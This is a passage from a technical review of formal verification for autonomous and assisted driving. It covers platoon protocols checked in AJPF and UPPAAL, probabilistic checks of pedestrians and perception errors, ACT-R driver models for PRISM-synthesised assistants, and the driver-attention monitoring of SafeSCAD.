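Even with a proof about its agent's beliefs, a vehicle can crash because a belief is false or a correct decision comes too late. AJPF does not model time or check whether the perception system's reports are accurate. Researchers have therefore combined checks of an agent's reasoning with tools that handle time and probability, first for vehicles in a platoon and later for a small electric vehicle that looks for a parking space among pedestrians.

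### Joining and leaving a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that travel close together, with a professional driver at the front and automatic control in the vehicles behind. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, wrote the driving agents as Gwendolen programs that exchange messages by radio. A vehicle that wants a place in the middle goes through these steps:

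1. Its agent asks the leader for a place in front of a particular vehicle, X.
2. If the platoon is below its maximum length, the leader tells X to drop back. Once X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends its agreement.
3. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the vehicle closes up on the one ahead.
5. When the distance is below 20 metres, the agent switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
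6. The leader tells X to close the gap to about 5 metres, then confirms that the vehicle has joined.

To leave the platoon, the agent sends the leader a request and waits for authorisation. The vehicle then drops back, the agent returns control of speed and steering to the driver, and the driver changes lane.

### Beliefs in one model, seconds in another

AJPF ran the follower's program against every combination of messages and perceptions that a single vehicle could receive. One property is that if the agent never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts a lane change:

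G ¬B agreed → G ¬A change_lane

Similar properties require the agent to believe that it has changed lane before it switches on automatic speed control, and that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead before it switches on automatic steering. A progress property requires the agent to eventually start the lane change if it has asked to join and the agreement arrives. Verifying the agent took about 12 hours, which rules out running AJPF on a whole platoon.

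The formula above covers only runs in which the agreement never arrives, so an agent that changed lane too early and received the agreement a second later would still satisfy it. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger form with the operator "unless", under which the agent may not start a lane change until it believes that the leader has agreed. Neither version constrains the driver, who steers at this stage and can change lane without the leader's agreement.

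To check timing, the team modelled a leader and three followers as timed automata in UPPAAL. They used engineers' estimates of 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change and 5 to 15 seconds each for adjusting a gap and closing up on the vehicle ahead. UPPAAL took under 3 seconds to confirm that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. It also confirmed that a vehicle receives the agreement only after the gap is open.

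The published ranges do not follow from the stated durations. Joining involves opening the gap, changing lane, closing up and reducing the gap again, which would take 30 to 70 seconds by those durations. Leaving would take 20 to 40 seconds. Both published ranges would be right if adjusting a gap took 15 to 25 seconds, so the model probably uses a different value from the text. An approval authority would want to know which value is right, since the proof applies only to the one in the model.

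The lane change is also the step that depends on a person. In the model, if the driver misses the time limit, the leader tells X to close the gap again. A driver who moves over just after the limit would be steering into a shrinking gap. The distance controllers may well prevent a collision, but Kamali and colleagues left those to control engineers and did not verify them.

AJPF and UPPAAL check different models, so the team had to show that the results add up. For AJPF, they removed the clocks from the model of the vehicle and the radio link, so that "a reply arrives within 3 seconds" became "a reply eventually arrives". The untimed model allows everything that the timed one allows, and more. If the agent never does something in the larger set of runs, it never does it in the smaller set either. For UPPAAL, they replaced the agent's program with an automaton that has the same inputs and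 outputs but no beliefs. Let V stand for a vehicle, P for an agent's program and C for the radio link, and let a prime mark a simplified version. The sign ∥ means "running alongside" and ⊨ means "satisfies". For two vehicles, with φ as the property about beliefs and τ as the one about time, the theorem is:

V₁′ ∥ P₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φ

V₂′ ∥ P₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φ

V₁ ∥ P₁′ ∥ C ∥ P₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ τ

therefore V₁ ∥ P₁ ∥ C ∥ P₂ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φ ∧ τ

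The argument works because the agents contain no timing of their own and no requirement combines beliefs with deadlines. A requirement can set a deadline, such as "the vehicle joins within 90 seconds", or concern a belief, such as "the agent believes that it has permission". Human-factor objectives often combine the two, as in "within 2 seconds of the driver looking up, the agent believes that she is ready", and the argument does not cover such requirements.

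The theorem also requires each automaton P′ to match its program P. Kamali and colleagues built the automata by hand, extracted formulas that describe their order of events, and checked those formulas on the agent program. This catches a mismatch only if one of the formulas covers it. They planned to generate the automata from the program automatically, which would give much stronger evidence of a match.

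### A driver who wants to leave

Under the platoon's written requirements, a vehicle must not leave without the leader's authorisation except in an emergency. The formula for AJPF omits this exception. It requires that an agent with the goal of leaving never switch off automatic speed control if it never believes it has authorisation. An agent that let its driver leave the platoon without authorisation in an emergency would fail this check.

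The omission matters most when the radio fails. If the leader's reply never comes, the verified agent keeps automatic speed control on indefinitely. Kamali and colleagues describe two procedures for communication delays, one to keep the platoon safe until the link recovers and one to dissolve the platoon if it does not. A driver would depend on these procedures after a radio failure, but the verified program omits them because AJPF failed to verify any property when they were included.

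Even with a working radio, a driver who feels unwell waits at least half a minute. The model's leader handles one request at a time, so the driver may wait longer if another vehicle is joining. The requirements for leaving cover authorisation and spacing, but not whether the driver is ready to take over. The emergency taxi of Alves and colleagues did have a belief for this, though a crude one.

### Other traffic around the platoon

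The 2016 proof assumed that lane changes are safe. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) replaced this assumption with a model of space. Each vehicle has a reservation, which is the stretch of lane it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. It can also make a claim on a neighbouring lane, like a driver indicating. Its controller turns the claim into a reservation only if no other vehicle's claim or reservation overlaps it, and gives up if the conflict persists. The researchers used an earlier proof in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to show that reservations never overlap. Because the structure of the agent program had not changed, they repeated only the UPPAAL checks, not the long AJPF run, and got the same ranges for joining and leaving.

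The proof assumes that all vehicles on the motorway keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that they all check for conflicts with the platoon before changing lane. The assumption about checking is strong, because human drivers sometimes cut in without looking. The assumption about distance, read literally, does not fit the platoon. At 25 m/s, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 62.5 metres to stop, while followers in the 2016 study normally drive about 5 metres apart. A different notion of braking distance must apply within the platoon, presumably one that relies on the vehicles braking together.

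### Pedestrians in a car park

In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) describe pedestrians' behaviour with probabilities, because pedestrians have no radio and follow no protocol. Their vehicle is a Tata Ace with a laser scanner and nine cameras, which they also reproduced in simulation. It looks for a free parking space at 5 mph and slows to 2 mph if something moving comes within 6 metres ahead or 2 metres on any other side. It stops if the distance falls to 3 metres ahead or 1 metre elsewhere. If someone is approaching fast, it stops at the 6-metre or 2-metre limit. A recorded voice tells people that they are free to move, so that vehicle and pedestrian don't each wait for the other.

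The driving agent is a BDI agent written in structured English, so that lawyers and insurers could read its plans after an accident. Before the vehicle drives, the model checker MCMAS compares the agent's rules with one another. The rules are consistent if they never make the same fact both true and false, and stable if the agent's reasoning always settles instead of going round in circles. For a fact b, consistency means:

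AG ¬( EX b ∧ EX ¬b )

AG means "in every reachable state" and EX means "in some next state", so no reachable state may have both a next state where b is true and one where b is false. MCMAS covered 1,052,670 reachable states in 0.038 seconds. It is much faster than AJPF because it works on a compact description of the rules. The check is also much narrower, because it tests whether the rules are consistent and stable, not whether they are safe. An agent whose only rule was to speed up on seeing a pedestrian would pass. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues tested the safety of the rules separately, with a worst-case calculation of distances.

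While the vehicle drives, the probabilistic model checker PRISM assesses its planned path. In each 100-millisecond reasoning cycle, the agent builds a small model of every moving road user nearby, and PRISM computes the highest probability that the vehicle will come too close to that road user. In the published example, a pedestrian and a car approach side by side and leave only a narrow gap.

| | Pedestrian | Oncoming car |
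|---|---|---|
| Assumed first reaction | Stops (0.1), keeps walking in the same lane (0.6) or moves behind the car (0.3) | Stops (0.1), slows down (0.6) or keeps its speed (0.3) |
| States in the model | 1,238 | 659 |
| Checking time | 0.036 s | 0.019 s |
| Maximum collision probability | 0.252 | 0.003 |

The figure of 0.252 applies to the path as first planned, without the rule that stops the vehicle at 3 metres, and it is meant to count any approach within 1 metre as a collision. It therefore does not mean that the vehicle hits one pedestrian in four. Its purpose is to make the agent look for a better path. However, the agent picks the option with the highest probability of success, and in a difficult situation even that probability may be low.

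The assumed reactions come from the team's recordings in car parks and from a public dataset of pedestrians and drivers. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers may not reflect real behaviour. People who have just heard a vehicle speak to them may also react differently from the people in the recordings.

The collision formula is also flawed. As printed, it counts a collision only if the positions of the vehicle and pedestrian differ along both axes, by no more than one unit on each. This excludes a pedestrian exactly in line with the vehicle or at the same point. The error may be only in the printed version, but if PRISM received the same formula, the result omits the most direct collisions.

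Time is also limited, since the two checks take 55 of the 100 milliseconds in a cycle. Checking three such pedestrians one after another would take 108 milliseconds, so the answer would come late. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, report a longer delay in earlier research on overtaking, where the check took about 20 milliseconds but compiling the model and passing messages took about 3 seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers 90 metres in that time. Chandler and colleagues avoided the delay by building a small model checker into a robot's code. It plans several moves ahead in real time, but assumes that nothing else in the scene moves.

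### From measured errors to a bound

PRISM can assess only the pedestrians that perception reports. If the cameras miss someone, the agent doesn't model her, so the calculation omits the risk of hitting her. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include such errors. With a conservative model, the true probability of safety is no lower than the model's worst case. The paper's example is an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect an obstacle ahead.

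Engineers first record how often the network detects the obstacle from various distances and group the results into bins of, say, 5 metres. Suppose it succeeds in 900 of 1,000 images in one bin. The true rate may differ a little from 0.9, so the method uses a confidence interval. To be 95% confident about 50 bins at once, each bin needs an interval with 99.9% confidence, which in this case runs from roughly 0.86 to 0.93. Detection also tends to improve as the car approaches, so the average for a bin may be wrong at both ends. A curve fitted to all the data estimates the change within the bin, and the method widens the interval by that amount on each side. If the curve rises by 0.04 across the bin, the interval becomes 0.82 to 0.97.

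Narrower bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images and so starts with a wider interval. A probabilistic model checker combines the intervals with a model of the car's braking and motion and computes the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the real system's probability lies within this range with the chosen confidence. The result holds if the motion model includes everything the car can do, the fitted curve does not understate the change within any bin, and the recorded images are typical of what the car will meet. Independence is also a concern, as it was at the pedestrian crossing, because the model makes detection depend only on the car's current state. Consecutive images from the same drive also look alike, so a thousand of them contain less information than the thousand independent images on which the confidence interval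 is based.

The team tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, collecting 181,000 data points in 500 runs at 6 m/s. In another 500 runs, which started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times, or in about two-thirds of the runs. The 95% confidence interval for the collision rate was 0.62 to 0.70. The new method's range contained this interval for every bin width, so the bound was valid. An older method that used the measured detection rates without intervals never produced a range containing the true value.

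### One missed pedestrian in 10,000

An invented case shows how much a small error rate matters. Suppose that a proof has shown a decision rule to be flawless: whenever the agent believes that a pedestrian is crossing, the car yields in time. Perception misses the pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and a small fleet has 1,000 encounters a day. The expected number of misses is:

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a day

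This is one miss every ten days, or about 37 a year. The proof remains correct because in each of these encounters the agent does not believe that anyone is there. Most misses may end harmlessly, since pedestrians also watch the traffic. If 1 in 100 leads to a collision, the fleet hits someone about once in 1,000 days. Improving the decision rule cannot lower that figure, but halving the miss rate would halve it.

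Showing that the miss rate is this low also takes a lot of driving. If the perception system missed nobody in 30,000 independent encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would still be about 1 in 10,000. The fleet would need 30 days to collect that evidence, and might have to start again with each new version of the perception software.

A single miss rate also doesn't distinguish serious misses from minor ones. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), missing a hazard could lead to a serious accident if it called for fast braking and a minor one if it called for slow braking. A developer would therefore do better to report a separate miss rate for pedestrians who appear at short range.

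### Matching the models to the road

Each of these proofs depends on several models describing the same vehicle. In the platoon, the hand-built automata must match the agent program, and the assumed durations must match real drivers and vehicles. In the car park, a translator generates the PRISM models from the agent's code, which reduces the risk of a mismatch. The probabilities must still match real pedestrians.

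Much recent work concerns how well a perception model matches real perception. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models perception as the true state of the world plus an error, and includes missed detections and measurement noise in the analysis of the controller. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses statistical bounds on the error in reachability analysis. The bounds vary with the vehicle's state, because a single bound wide enough for the worst state would be too pessimistic in other states.

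Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, assess the safety of a vehicle that moves to a new environment. They build a model with probability intervals from data in the old environment and compute a bound on safety. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within the old intervals. The result gives both the bound and the confidence that it holds, for example 90% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. If the new environment is foggier, the confidence drops, and the developer can see that the old bound may no longer apply.

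Some states of the model have very little data, so Peper and colleagues use the median confidence across states as their overall figure. Up to half the states may then fit worse than this figure suggests, and those could be the ones with a pedestrian in the road. Their theorem applies to the most conservative version of the method, which uses the worst state's confidence instead of the median. They tested the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and a standard toy problem in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, so its performance on real roads is unknown.

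A developer could also check a perception model against recorded drives, as Ishii did for the Autoware controller. This would need an independent record of who was on the road, because a monitor that relies on the car's own cameras cannot count the pedestrians those cameras missed.

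## Driver assistance designed with a model of the human driver

When software only assists a human driver, the driver makes most of the decisions, so a proof about the software alone covers little of what the car will do. Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, therefore included a simulated driver in their model. They used PRISM to compute how likely this driver is to crash and then design an assistant that lowers that probability. Eiras (2018), in *To Err is Human*, the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the driver profiles, model sizes and trade-offs that the paper leaves out.

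### ACT-R and the simulated driver

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of how people perceive, remember, decide and act. John Anderson first presented it in 1983. It is meant to reproduce human limits as well as abilities, so its memories decay and its motor skills are imperfect. It has two layers, one for vision and movement and one for memory, which contains facts, such as the speed limit, and rules, such as "if the car ahead is slow, try to overtake".

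In 2006, Dario Salvucci published an ACT-R model of a driver on a multi-lane highway. It runs control, monitoring and decision-making modules in a loop.

The control module steers by looking at two points. A near point, 10 metres ahead, shows whether the car is in the middle of its lane, and a far point shows how the road bends. To change lanes, the driver simply starts looking at the points in the other lane. The rule for acceleration uses the time headway h, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed:

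Δa = k₁ Δh + k₂ (h − h₀) Δt

Here Δa is the change in acceleration over one cycle of length Δt, h₀ is the driver's preferred headway, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The driver eases off when the headway is shrinking or too short, and speeds up when it is long.

In the monitoring module, the driver has a 0.2 probability in each cycle of checking one of four areas (left or right lane, ahead or behind) and remembering what is there. The decision-making module determines when to change lanes. A driver in the right lane decides to overtake when the headway drops below a threshold. Before changing lanes, the driver recalls the nearest car in the other lane and looks again.

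### From a simulation to a finite model

PRISM needs a finite number of states, but the simulated driver's position and speed vary continuously. Eiras first considered dividing the road into a grid, but with 10-centimetre cells on a 500-metre road, the control module alone would have had about 6.89 billion states. He instead simulated the lane changes in advance and stored the results in a table, so a whole lane change is one step in the finite model. For example, a car that pulls out 20 metres behind another, with both at 15 m/s, takes 6 seconds and 119 metres to change lanes and ends up at 23 m/s. The table has 34,400 rows. It stops at gaps of 43 metres because no lane change from further back led to a crash.

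The decision-making module changed more. Salvucci's driver follows fixed thresholds, but people differ, so Eiras gave the driver a probability of pulling out to overtake:

p = e^(−αh)

The constant α is 1 for an aggressive driver, 0.6 for an average one and 0.4 for a cautious one. At a headway of 2 seconds, these drivers pull out with probabilities of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.45. The aggressive driver has the lowest probability because aggression in this model means pulling out late. It also means cutting back in early. Once 10 metres past the slower car, the aggressive driver returns to the right lane with probability 0.82, compared with 0.48 for the average driver and 0.16 for the cautious one.

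The finite model leaves out glances and memory, which would have made it too large to check, and uses a random error in the judged distance instead. Eiras and colleagues attribute the driver's crashes partly to memory decay and distraction, but the model they checked represents neither directly. It keeps Salvucci's rules for steering and acceleration but little of ACT-R's account of thinking.

### The driver's probabilities and the assistant's choices

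The driver alone forms a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. A state records the car's position, lane, speed and acceleration, the time, and whether control or decision-making comes next. The other car travels at a constant speed, so the time also determines its position. PRISM computes the probability that a run ends in a crash.

Adding the assistant turns the chain into a Markov decision process, because the assistant can choose between actions in many states. The driver's behaviour is still represented by probabilities. A strategy specifies which action the assistant takes in each situation. Once the strategy is fixed, only probabilities remain, so the chance of a crash is a single number.

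At each decision, the assistant can suggest changing lanes, continuing or slowing down. The model describes the driver's response with a compliance level γ between 0 and 1. With probability γ the driver does as the assistant suggests, and otherwise the driver follows his or her own inclination. If the driver would have changed lanes with probability p anyway, a suggestion to do so raises the probability to:

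γ + (1 − γ) p

Suppose that p is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. Suppose also that the probability of a later crash is 0.1 after a lane change, 0.4 after continuing and 0.2 after slowing down. The three suggestions then lead to these results:

| Suggestion | Driver changes lanes | Driver continues | Driver slows down | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Continue | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.319 |
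| Slow down | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.299 |

The best strategy is to suggest a lane change, but the suggestion makes little difference with such an unresponsive driver. With a fully compliant driver, the three crash probabilities would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The tool calculates the numbers for later crashes in the same way, one step further on, so in effect it works backwards from the end of the road.

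The assistant can also act directly on the car by changing the driver's acceleration by 1 m/s² in either direction and by choosing among three settings that alter the steering during a lane change. Eiras kept the corrections small so that the assistant would not switch abruptly between strong acceleration and braking. The assistant's own contribution can change by at most 2 m/s² per one-second step of the model, which crudely limits jerk.

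### Trading one aim against another

An assistant that only minimised crashes might never let its driver overtake. The thesis therefore gives PRISM two aims, a low probability of crashing and a high probability of reaching the end of the road within a set time. Finding a strategy for several aims at once is called multi-objective synthesis. An engineer can set a bound on one aim and ask for the best value of the other, or ask for the Pareto curve, which is the set of all results in which neither aim can improve without worsening the other.

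Three invented strategies show the idea:

| Strategy | Probability of a crash | Probability of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Overtake early | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Overtake late | 0.06 | 0.70 |

Overtaking early dominates overtaking late because it leads to fewer crashes and more on-time arrivals. If these three strategies are the only ones available, overtaking early and staying behind are both on the Pareto curve, and choosing between them requires judging how much risk a punctual arrival is worth. If the probability of a crash must be at most 0.03, only staying behind qualifies. However, a strategy can also be randomised. If the assistant overtakes early with probability one third and otherwise stays behind, the probability of a crash is exactly 0.03 and that of arriving on time rises to 0.60. A driver might object to an assistant that makes decisions about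 her safety at random. A fixed priority order among the aims would avoid the need to weigh one against the other.

In one of Eiras's examples, a cautious driver at 24 m/s approaches two slower vehicles on a 400-metre road. The lowest achievable crash probability is 0.158. Eiras then asked for the strategy most likely to finish in under 16 seconds while keeping the crash probability no higher than 0.158, so the assistant could not give up any safety to save time.

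Another example is the rule that drivers should leave the overtaking lane promptly, which is partly a courtesy to faster traffic. The proxy is a cost of 1 for each step the car spends in the left lane. For an aggressive driver at 30 m/s, 50 metres behind a car at 22 m/s, the plotted curve shows that cutting the expected cost from about 2.6 to about 1.6 raises the probability of a crash from roughly 0.15 to 0.5. A flaw in the specification may explain part of this increase. A crash ends the run and stops the cost from accumulating, so the assistant can lower the cost by letting the driver crash early. A better specification would add a cost for crashing or count only the runs that reach the end of the road.

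Eiras also used PRISM to look for a strategy that makes a crash more likely, to see what an attacker could do with the same tool. For the same driver and speeds, PRISM found one that raised the crash probability from 0.3935 to 0.5326. A strategy that is "correct by construction" is only guaranteed to meet its specification, which could be to cause an accident.

### Results on a 500-metre road

In the paper's main scenario, the driver travels at 25 m/s in the right lane of a two-lane highway, 50 metres behind a car at 15 m/s. The assistant reduces the probability of a crash within 500 metres from 0.489 to 0.242. Eiras and colleagues also tried 100 random scenarios, in which the median crash probability fell and the median probability of finishing within 21 seconds rose. They optimised the two aims separately. According to the thesis, the safest and fastest results may therefore need different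 strategies, but computing a Pareto curve for every scenario would have taken too long.

The models are small by the standards of the field. In a sample of ten scenarios, models of the driver alone had between 85 and 364 states, and models of the driver with the assistant had between 12,213 and 448,145. But building a model with the assistant took nearly five minutes on a laptop, and the drive lasts about 20 seconds, so a car would need its strategies in advance. Eiras estimated that building models for all 600,000 combinations of driver profile, speeds and starting gap would take 2,083 days. A manufacturer could spread the work over many computers, but each additional vehicle on the road multiplies the number of combinations.

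The thesis also shows that the results depend strongly on compliance. The table gives the lowest crash probability that each design achieved for an aggressive driver in two scenarios. The values are approximate because they come from plotted curves.

| Assistant | 21 m/s, 70 m behind a car at 19 m/s | 30 m/s, 50 m behind a car at 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only, γ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggestions only, γ = 0.1 | 0.285 | 0.294 |
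| Suggestions and acceleration, γ = 0.1 | about 0.16 | about 0.21 |
| Suggestions, acceleration and steering, γ = 0.1 | about 0.12 | about 0.14 |

Suggestions alone prevent every crash if the driver always follows them, so a developer who assumed full compliance could derive a misleading proof that the car needs no automatic intervention.

### How realistic is the modelled driver?

The figure of 0.242 is exact for the modelled driver, apart from rounding in the calculation. How well it applies to a real driver depends on how closely the model resembles one, and the evidence for this is uneven. According to Eiras, Salvucci used data from real driving to correct the rules for steering and acceleration. But Eiras had no data for the three driver profiles or the lane-change formulas, and he also assumed the compliance level. Each crash probability in the final lane-change table is an average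 of 100 simulated attempts, so if a manoeuvre led to a crash 3% of the time, about one such entry in 20 would show no crashes.

The crash rates are a reason for doubt. In the paper's main scenario, a driver who braked at 2 m/s² from the start would match the other car's speed after 5 seconds, with 25 metres to spare. In the first scenario of the table above, a driver who held a speed of 21 m/s would reach the end of the road still more than 20 metres behind the other car. Yet the modelled driver crashes in more than a quarter of runs there, even with the best suggestions. Real drivers deal with such situations every day and very rarely crash. One likely cause is that the program printed in the thesis never lets the car brake harder than 2 m/s², so a driver who has sped up towards a slower car cannot brake harder in an emergency.

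These absolute probabilities are therefore of no use in a safety case. Comparisons between designs may be sounder, as Eiras argues, but they are not reliable either, because much of the assistant's advantage might disappear if the modelled driver could brake hard. Eiras questions how accurate and useful the resulting assistants are, and both the thesis and the paper call for validation against real data before deployment.

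### Drivers who differ or adapt

The best strategy for one driver can be the wrong one for another. Suppose an assistant can either suggest a lane change or brake gently by itself. After the suggestion, the probability of a crash is 0.1% if the driver complies and 2% if not. With automatic braking, it is 0.9% whether or not the driver would have complied. If a driver complies 80% of the time, the suggestion is better, with a crash probability of 0.48%. If the driver complies only half the time, that probability rises to 1.05%, and braking is better. The two options are equally safe at a compliance rate of about 58%.

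Interval models address this problem. The engineer enters a range for each uncertain probability, and the tool finds the strategy with the best worst case. With a range of 50% to 90% for compliance, it would choose automatic braking, because its worst case of 0.9% is lower than the alternative's 1.05%. Cleaveland and colleagues used intervals in a similar way for perception errors. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe such "uncertain" or "robust" Markov models as representing limited knowledge, for example when a model comes from data. They also mention parametric model checking, which can show how a result varies with an unknown quantity and so would find the switch at 58%.

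This reply works only if the real driver falls within the range, and a range wide enough to cover everyone may rule out every useful suggestion. In the example, the crash probability is 2% if the driver never follows the suggestion. An engineer could go further and model the driver as an opponent in a game, but suggestions will usually fail to prevent a crash if the driver is trying to cause one.

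Drivers' adaptation to the assistant is harder to model than the differences between drivers. A driver who has received several needless suggestions may start to ignore them, while one who has come to rely on the assistant may look at the road less. In the model of Eiras and colleagues, γ is constant and the driver's own inclinations are the same with and without the assistant. Intervals can cover some of this change but do not represent its cause. To represent the cause, the model's state would have to include the driver's experience with the assistant, such as the number of recent false alarms. This would make the model larger and require data on how trust changes over weeks of driving.

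### Cognitive models and learned models

Engineers can also train a driver model on recorded traffic instead of building it from a theory of the mind. Learned models are fast and increasingly accurate in routine driving, but driver assistance matters most in unusual situations. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) reports that ADAPT, a leading learned model, reproduced human behaviour poorly in a critical scenario with a lateral incursion. This was probably because ADAPT's training goals were too simple and its training data contained too few emergencies. The paper's own model is cognitive, although its developers suggest using learned predictions inside it.

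Learned models can also be too accident-prone. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), models trained on highway data crashed and left the road considerably more often than three older models based on simple rules. The comparison did not include cognitive models, but the ACT-R driver in PRISM would probably not have done well in it. Its basis in psychology does not make it realistic, because assumed formulas have replaced half of that psychology.

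The advantage of a cognitive model is that its parts have testable meanings. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up in the driver's mind until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. The paper reports that the model predicted drivers' decisions well in simulator experiments. An engineer can use such a model to examine what happens if evidence builds up more slowly, as it might in a tired driver. Learned models often don't expose the decision process in this way. Much of the discussion of learned models also omits distraction. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025), for example, explicitly excludes drivers' physical and psychological states.

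The most serious objection to using learned models to design an assistant is that recordings of unassisted drivers contain no reactions to its suggestions. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the same problem with recordings of ordinary traffic, which do not show how people would have reacted if another vehicle had behaved differently. They see three possible remedies: data from deliberate interventions, which are rare and expensive; artificial additions to the training data; or an explicit causal model of how people respond. A cognitive model could serve as the causal model, but it would need its own experimental support. Researchers could give suggestions to one group of drivers and none to another, then check whether the difference between the groups matches the assumed γ.

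## Keeping the driver attentive during automated driving

The driver in Eiras's model drives the whole time, and the assistant only advises or corrects. In conditional automation, the driver may do nothing for an hour and then have to resume driving within seconds. In that time she has to put down her phone, work out where the other vehicles are and decide what to do. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, note that people find it extremely difficult to stay attentive while overseeing an automated system. Their approach, SafeSCAD (Safety of Shared Control in Autonomous Driving), uses alerts and changes of speed to manage the driver's attention before she has to take over.

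### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is the time between the car's request and the driver resuming manual control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reviews studies whose mean takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 45 metres in 2.72 seconds and 330 metres in 19.79 seconds. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

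Some of this spread comes from how researchers make the request. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) mentions an average of 19.8 seconds in a study that used a countdown, where drivers may have taken longer because they had the time. It also cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies that found shorter takeover times in urgent situations, when drivers were not using a handheld device, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Another study it cites found that takeover time and quality seem to be independent. Drivers can take far longer to stabilise the car than to take the wheel, up to 40 seconds in one experiment.

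Recent experiments are designed to separate these influences. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes one in a driving simulator at TU Delft. Each participant took over nine times on a two-lane motorway, once for each combination of traffic density (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and memory-task difficulty (three levels), so differences between people do not distort the comparison. However, each request came only 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, so the experiment can show how busy drivers respond but provides little evidence about drivers who have been inactive for an hour. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), which uses the same design, adds that requests came only on straight roads, to reduce simulator sickness.

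*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) instead varied the time budget, giving 37 participants 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation stopped driving. Participants took control by pressing a button on the steering wheel. This is easy to time but, like a first touch of the wheel, doesn't fully show that a driver is ready.

### The four stages of SafeSCAD

SafeSCAD is meant for cars that keep their lane at up to 60 km/h and can stop by themselves if the driver does not respond to a request. Such a stop may leave the car stationary in a motorway lane, so Calinescu and colleagues treat it as a last resort. To make it less frequent, SafeSCAD repeats four stages:

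1. **Monitor.** Eye-tracking glasses record where the driver looks, and a smartwatch measures her heart rate and how much her hand sweats. The car supplies its speed, lane position, steering angle and pedal positions.
2. **Analyse.** DeepTake, the neural network of Pakdamanian and colleagues, predicts whether the driver would respond to a request, how quickly, and how well she would then drive. SafeSCAD combines these predictions with the car's speed to classify her as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.
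3. **Plan.** A controller, which here means a program that manages the driver's attention, chooses a combination of alerts and a speed.
4. **Execute.** The car gives the alerts and changes its speed.

An attentive driver can respond in time even at the highest permitted speed. If the driver is inattentive, the car must stop unless her attention improves within a set period. A UK consultation proposed 15 seconds for this period. A semi-attentive state falls between these two and gives the car a chance to act early.

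The alerts can be visual, acoustic or haptic, such as a vibrating seat. The controller acts when the driver's attention level changes, and again each time a timer expires while she is not fully attentive, so it can try a different alert if the first one fails. Once she is attentive, it switches off the alerts and returns the car to normal speed.

### Attention as a continuous-time Markov chain

The Markov models of earlier sections moved in discrete steps, but attention can lapse at any moment. Calinescu and colleagues therefore use a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each transition has a rate instead of a probability. The rate is the expected number of transitions per unit of time spent in the starting state. If the rates out of a state add up to r, the probability of leaving it within time t is:

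1 − e^(−rt)

The probability that a particular transition happens first is its share of r.

An invented driver with only two states, attentive and inattentive, shows how to use such a model. She loses attention at a rate of 0.1 per minute and regains it at 0.5 per minute, so she is attentive for 10 minutes at a time on average and inattentive for 2. In the long run she must regain attention as often as she loses it. If p is the share of time she is inattentive, then:

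0.1 (1 − p) = 0.5 p

This gives p = 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. If alerts raise the rate at which she regains attention to 2 per minute, shortening the average lapse to 30 seconds, p falls to 0.1 / 2.1, or about 5%. On a four-hour drive, the alerts would cut her inattentive time from 40 minutes to about 11. The same percentages give the chance that she is inattentive when a takeover request arrives at a random moment.

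The calculation assumes constant rates, so it treats a driver who has been absorbed in a film for an hour as just as likely to look up in the next minute as one who started watching ten seconds ago. Pakdamanian and colleagues point out that drivers may need longer to shift their attention after a prolonged activity, so the assumption is doubtful for long lapses, which matter most.

### Searching for a controller

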